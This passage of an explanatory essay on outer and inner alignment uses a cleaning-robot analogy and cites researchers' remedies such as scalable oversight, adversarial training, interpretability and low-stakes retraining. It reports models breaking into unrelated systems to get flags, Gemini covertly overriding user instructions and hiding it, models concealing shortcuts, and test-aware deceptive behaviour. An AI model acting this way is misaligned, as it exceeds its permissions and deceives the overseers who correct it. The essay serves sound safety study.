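| Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped 40% of the time |

The first row makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely, because changing what the model said about its surroundings barely changed what it did. The last two rows suggest that the model tended to continue what it was already doing. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, which could occur in a system with no fixed goal.

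Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and no attempt to evade oversight or work with other agents. This counts against a hidden plan to gain influence, although a model that hid such a plan carefully would leave little evidence. The models behaved more as if they were trying to get the flag. If training had rewarded flags obtained by any method, that goal would be close to X, and the incidents would mainly illustrate the first problem.

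Anthropic looked in training for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. The reasoning appeared in training runs but did not become more common as they went on, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage it.

A second model provides a better clue about what the models were pursuing. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model went looking for it and broke into unrelated systems nearby. Researchers replayed the point at which the model discovered the shutdown, changing only the instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model ended the task every time, within four turns. A model pursuing the flag above everything else would have kept searching.

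However, the new instructions both allowed the model to stop and promised that it would lose nothing by stopping. Researchers could test these changes separately. If permission alone is enough to make the model stop, it was probably trying to do what it thought its instructions required. A model that stops only when it expects no penalty is probably tracking its score, as the late version of o3 did in the contrastive-beliefs experiment.

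Simulations can't fully show how the models would behave in another real incident. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

### Disobedience for another cause

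In most of these recent cases, the model broke rules to finish its task. Cyber Magazine (2026) describes one in which Gemini worked against its instructions. In a test involving an experiment that raised a welfare concern, the model intervened in 19 of 20 runs, covertly in 11 of them. When questioned, it said it had put its own assessment of the experiment's safety and validity above the user's instructions and had hidden its actions to avoid detection.

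This comes closer to evidence of the second problem, because the model repeatedly gave up what the user asked for and seems to have pursued something else. But the user's instructions are not X, the goal the model was optimised for. Developers also train models to take harm seriously, and the rewards may have favoured intervening. Researchers would need to compare the behaviour with those rewards, then block the model's first way of intervening and see whether it finds another, even if that lowers its score.

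## Do the two problems need different remedies?

If the cleaning robot covers its camera, the designers can replace the camera with an inspector. If it scatters dust, they can train it in rooms where the bins open. Neither fix works for the other robot. In rooms with sealed bins, an inspector would give full marks to a robot that will later scatter dust. Training in rooms where the bins open doesn't lower the score a robot gets for covering its camera. Designers can rarely diagnose the problem this clearly, so they usually combine several remedies.

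### Better scores

The most direct remedy for the first problem is a better X, and one way to get it is to ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare attempts at a task, a model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions become the reward. Raters shown one video of the robot sweeping and another of it hanging a cloth over the camera would prefer the sweeping, so hanging the cloth would get a lower reward.

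Christiano told Filan that this method makes its main assumption clear, which is that people can tell which of two attempts is better. His example was an AI that writes emails for him. He could rate each email as it goes out, but an AI that has sent a hundred billion emails may know better than he does what gets a friendly reply. He could wait for the reply and rate the whole exchange, or look back after three years and ask whether the emails helped build a lasting friendship. Waiting makes the result easier to judge, but it gives the AI more room to manipulate the evidence he judges by. Even a thousand readers might not be able to say which of two drafts of an infrastructure bill was better.

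Scalable oversight refers to methods of checking work that people can't reliably check unaided. Hubinger explains in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that this is difficult because, although people can correct a mistake they recognise and try again, they may never find out that a system smarter than they are has made one. He thought at the time that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, alignment researcher Jan Leike described the work so far as alignment "on easy mode".

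Better oversight helps with the second problem only if the wrong goal affects behaviour that someone scores, and in the sealed training rooms it doesn't.

### Harder tests and a look inside

Adversarial training deals with this by looking for situations where the policy behaves badly. People or other AI systems propose difficult cases, the designers score the policy's behaviour in them, and training continues with those cases included. For the dust-scattering robot, someone has to think of testing it with a bin that opens.

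Training on more varied cases helps only if X is right in those cases. If the robot is scored using a camera, training it in a new room with a cloth may teach it to cover the lens. Christiano expects that finding a good objective will be much like finding a good specification for adversarial training, which is one reason he works on the objective first. Even with a perfect X, wider tests may miss a downstream daemon, which behaves well whenever it might be in a test.

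Turner describes how adversarial training could do harm. Suppose an AI already cares about people, and its designers search for situations in which it would leave the lab without permission. They find a case where it wrongly believes that someone outside is dying and that there is no time to ask. It leaves to help, and training penalises it. This may teach it to respect the rule but also weaken the concern for people that made it leave.

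Interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, could reveal a wrong goal before it causes bad behaviour. Researchers might find that the robot tracks the total dust it has swept up, then alter that internal quantity and see whether its plans change. Hubinger thinks that, as models improve, this kind of oversight may remain more reliable than watching behaviour. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly in a test, but it isn't clear that it can do so without thinking about the test. To check their tools, researchers can build "model organisms", models deliberately given a known fault, and see whether the tools find it.

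An interpretability tool applied to the robot that covers its camera would find exactly the goal that the designers trained it to have, so checking Y against X would reveal nothing wrong. Comparing Y with V would reveal the problem, but fixing it would still require a better X. Adding the tool's findings to X is risky because training may then remove the signs of the goal without removing the goal, much as the penalty in Google's accidental run led the model not to mention its shortcuts.

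| Remedy | Robot that covers the camera | Robot that scatters dust |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the camera with an inspector | Covering the camera no longer pays | No change while the bins are sealed |
| Add rooms with a cloth, scored by the camera | Training rewards covering, ten points against nine | Doesn't expose the dust goal |
| Add rooms with bins that open | No change | Scattering loses points |
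| Read the goal from the network | Finds the goal that X rewards | Finds a goal that differs from X |

Developers can also treat one problem while leaving the other in place. Anthropic used a technique called inoculation prompting, in which it told its model that cheating was acceptable. This prevented the wider misbehaviour but not the cheating, which X still rewarded. Developers can also reduce the harm a system does by monitoring it and limiting its access, without first diagnosing whether the fault lies in X or in Y.

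### When constant retraining is enough

Christiano prefers to divide the work by how much harm a single decision can do. His essay *Low-stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and care mainly about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This excludes situations where AI systems can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

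He argues that a good X is nearly enough in that setting. The designers don't have to predict every unfamiliar room the robot will enter. They can let it work, score what it does, and keep retraining it. When it first meets a bin that opens, it may scatter dust for a while, but retraining on the new scores will correct this before the total loss becomes large.

The formal version considers a sequence of T decisions. Write U_t(y) for the expected value of choosing output y at step t if the AI is aligned at every later step. Let ρ be the largest difference that any one choice can make to this value, including its lasting effects. Let k be the delay in retraining, so that the system making decision t + k has learned from everything up to decision t. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within

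$$C\,\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

where C is a constant.

To see where this comes from, write y_t for what the AI actually does and y*_t for what an aligned version would do at the same step. When k is 1, the total loss is

$$\sum_t \big[\,U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\,\big]$$

Each term measures the harm one decision causes if everything goes well afterwards. The next term starts from the situation that decision left, so the sum counts every loss once. Results from online learning, the theory of systems that learn as they act, can bound such sums by a constant multiple of √T.

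For the cleaning robot, treat each shift as one decision and start every shift in a fresh room. The worst choice then costs nine hours of clean floor, so ρ = 9. With C set to 1 for illustration, the limits are:

| Shifts, T | Clean hours available | Loss limit if k = 1 | Loss limit if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 90 (10%) | 900 (100%) |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 900 (1%) | 9,000 (10%) |
| 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 9,000 (0.1%) | 90,000 (1%) |

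The total loss can keep growing, but it shrinks as a share of the available hours, because going from a hundred shifts to a million multiplies the number of shifts by ten thousand and the limit on the loss by only a hundred. Slow retraining raises that limit. With a delay of ten shifts, the limit for the first hundred shifts covers every available hour, so it guarantees nothing.

The theorem behind the √T applies to convex losses, which have no suboptimal local minima for training to get stuck in. Neural network losses aren't convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold anyway, if the aligned model isn't much harder for training to find than an unaligned one. He also concedes that nobody can compute U_t exactly, since the best decision may depend on facts that take years to emerge.

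The problem is still hard when the stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, things can still get worse gradually, because nobody can supply the X that retraining needs. One reader of his essay later declared the low-stakes problem essentially solved, which seems premature if the hard part is judging work that people can't follow. Hubinger and Leike thought that part was still untested.

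### One decision in a quadrillion

The limit depends on ρ being small. Christiano gave Filan the example of a system that appears to work well but, in "one in every quadrillion decisions", starts killing all the humans. If its designers test it on a billion decisions, they have about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing this happen. If copies of the system then make a trillion decisions a day, it will happen once every thousand days on average.

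A single decision can now destroy everything at stake, so ρ is at least as large as the total at stake. The formula still holds, but it allows a total loss after one decision. Retraining can't help either, because it corrects a mistake only if people are still there to do the retraining. This can happen even if the system meets nothing new. A rare input may become common after deployment, or it may stay rare and eventually come up anyway. Christiano groups these two cases together because in both the system fails on something that training didn't cover.

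The high-stakes half of his split makes the opposite assumption, that designers can recognise a catastrophe or can trust their assessments of what actions are worth. They then have to build a system that never causes a catastrophe, even in rare or unfamiliar situations.

In another interview with Filan, Hubinger explained why constant retraining doesn't remove the second problem. Every new input is a small deployment, in which the system has to act before anyone can train it on the result. Retraining only adds a way to correct mistakes afterwards, so the main danger is an action too harmful to undo. Christiano's definition of low stakes fits this view because it rules out such actions. In a low-stakes setting, a policy may well pursue the wrong Y, but letting it act to find this out won't cause irreversible harm.

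Low and high stakes therefore don't correspond exactly to the first and second problems. The one-in-a-quadrillion failure could come from a planner waiting for an opportunity to cause it, or from a faulty reflex with no goal. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes, describes another awkward case, a catastrophe that requires a hundred steps, each harmless by itself. This seems to be high-stakes by Christiano's definition, because the first ninety-nine steps do no damage if the AI is aligned afterwards, but the last one completes the catastrophe. The notes suggest treating each step as a harm, so that training could discourage the early ones. The designers would then have to recognise those steps, so they would again face the difficulty of finding a good X.

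### Why make the assumption about the world?

Researchers who want to study X alone could assume that the system will adopt whatever objective they train it on. Christiano thinks this is dangerous because it assumes that part of the unfinished algorithm already works. Researchers who look for the best solution under that assumption will tend to find ones that rely mostly on it.

For example, designers might reward the robot for accurately predicting how clean the building will be in fifty years. If they assume it wants a good score, they can expect its honest best guess, even though nobody will check it for decades. Christiano says if he had assumed models try to minimise their training loss, he might have relied on incentives for very long-term predictions, which he considers basically a dead end. If he had assumed models generalise correctly from a good objective, he might also have neglected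 how they generalise from questions people can evaluate to questions people can't.

The low-stakes assumption is about the environment, so it can't hide a gap in the algorithm in this way. It may be false of the real world, but a researcher can state it precisely and check whether a proposed method works when it is true. The essay *The alignment problems* also favours the split between low-stakes and high-stakes problems because solutions to both would point towards a solution to the whole, whereas the outer and inner problems are too vaguely defined to combine like this.

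Even so, Christiano doubts that the final set of techniques will divide neatly along this line or any similar one. He expects that a good objective will require a way of "knowing what the model knows", so that raters can't miss a problem the model is aware of. This would also help catch a model that was planning to misbehave. He treats outer alignment as a warm-up problem, useful to work on first even if nobody can later say which part of the finished method solved it.

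### One hard problem, or two harder ones?

Turner thinks the outer/inner division makes alignment harder. His essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) criticises the plan Christiano described to Filan, which is to find a good objective and then get a system to adopt it.

Turner thinks an objective that a very capable agent could safely maximise is both unnecessary and extremely hard to find. Researchers haven't found one even for simple-sounding tasks, such as making diamonds or copying a strawberry. Like Christiano, he thinks an agent could tamper with any physical scoring process. Penalising tampering doesn't solve this, because an agent that cares about its long-run score could accept a few early penalties in return for permanently high scores.

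Turner also sees no need for the system to care about only one thing. People care about many things, and a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to maximise his brain's reward signal. An AI that valued both people and paperclips might protect the people and make some paperclips too. But its good values would have to be strong enough to survive. Turner compares a weak value to a fear of spiders that someone decides to remove through therapy.

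Turner sees reward as a chisel, so he cares about the thinking it produces in the policy. For example, a dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, although lifted paws aren't the goal. Turner suspects that reward matters most in the early and middle stages of training, because a superintelligent system could block further changes to itself or set its own reward.

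Turner would presumably welcome the robot whose two mismatches cancel out, since its goal is a clean floor. He takes the mismatch between human values and the brain's reward system as evidence against requiring X to match V and Y to match X. He counts this as about one bit of evidence, which would roughly double the odds in favour of his view.

Turner's essay includes a dialogue with an imagined defender of the division, who reasonably argues that designers control the reward much more directly than the values a network learns, and that one objective can be harder to exploit than another even if neither is perfectly safe. The defender adds that rewarding wins works well for a game such as chess, and that nobody needs to plan which habits of thought each reward will strengthen. Turner agrees about chess, because its rules are clear and the whole board is visible. He also agrees that designers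 should generally reward good behaviour and penalise bad behaviour.

That last concession preserves much of the case for better scores. If rewards shape values, rewards that regularly favour convincing falsehoods will tend to produce bad values, whether or not the reward is supposed to represent anyone's goal. Turner's argument is stronger against the demand that X be safe under unlimited optimisation than against improving scores. But designers who drop that demand need to predict which values their training will produce. Turner doesn't expect a precise theory of this in time, although he thinks even rough analysis would help. Shah compares the idea that training optimises for reward to Newtonian mechanics, and Turner's account to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to use.

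### Can X and Y be compared at all?

Another objection is that X and Y are different types of object, since X ranks policies and Y ranks a single policy's options. Some critics conclude that there is no gap to close, because the two are not on the same scale.

Defenders reply that goals can conflict even when they rank different options. A robot that wants to fill the world with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with staples control different bodies and choose between different movements, but they are still trying to push the same world in different directions. We can compare X and Y through their effects too. Let π_Y be the policy that pursues Y as well as possible, and choose a range of situations D. The mismatch is then the score on X that this policy gives up:

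$$\text{mismatch}_D = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_D[X(\pi)] - \mathbb{E}_D[X(\pi_Y)]$$

With the inspector, the dust-scattering robot has a mismatch of 9 − 9 = 0 in the training rooms and 9 − 0 = 9 in the deployment room. This partly answers the objection by giving "Y matches X" a clear meaning, but only for a stated range of situations in which someone can apply X. A mismatch of zero also doesn't show that the robot has a copy of X inside it.

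### Hubinger's later definitions

Hubinger has revised the definitions several times since 2019. In one version, an objective is outer aligned if every model that is optimal under it, given perfect optimisation and unlimited data, is aligned. Turner points out that this is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where the data depend on what the agent does. For example, someone who likes sweets and has sworn never to visit a dentist will never collect data from a dental visit.

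Hubinger later proposed that developers state a training goal, which describes how the model they want works inside, and a training rationale, which explains why training will produce that model. Outer alignment then means finding a reward such that a model that optimises it would be a good training goal, and inner alignment means finding a rationale that leads to such a model. The original terminology presumed that the right way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned objective and then aim for a model that optimises it. Hubinger considered this the terminology's biggest mistake and wrote that the new definitions exposed it. Developers can give a training goal and rationale without presuming that this approach is right.

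In 2025 Hubinger described outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that their good behaviour extends to situations people can't check. These definitions don't require the model to contain a copy of its reward, which avoids much of Turner's criticism. They also fit the remedies better, because scalable oversight addresses the first problem, while interpretability and the study of generalisation address the second. But the two problems can still arise together in practice. If people can neither judge a model's work nor trust its behaviour in tests, Hubinger thinks developers will need a training method they have reason to trust before using it, probably because it worked on model organisms.

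### Does Christiano's distinction survive?

Christiano's basic distinction describes two ways to be disappointed. It doesn't prescribe a remedy, such as finding a perfect X or making Y match it. The robot with the clean-floor goal would disappoint nobody, so it wouldn't count as a failure of either kind. Turner's main criticism therefore applies to the two-step plan but not to this distinction.

Christiano has also relaxed the plan's requirements. He told Turner that the reward only has to correlate with what people want in the situations the agent can reach, well enough that the agent can't predict where the two will differ. This is still hard to achieve when the agent is very capable, since even the cleaning robot can predict that a cloth will block a camera.

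The objection about types does little to weaken Christiano's wording either. Christiano says only that Y went along with X during training, which can just mean that a policy pursuing Y scored well on X. The wording also assumes that a system has one definite Y, and this is easier to challenge. If Turner is right that trained systems will have many values, each active in different situations, a single system could pursue its score in one task, a user's wishes in another and something else in a third. Designers would then have to diagnose each one separately.
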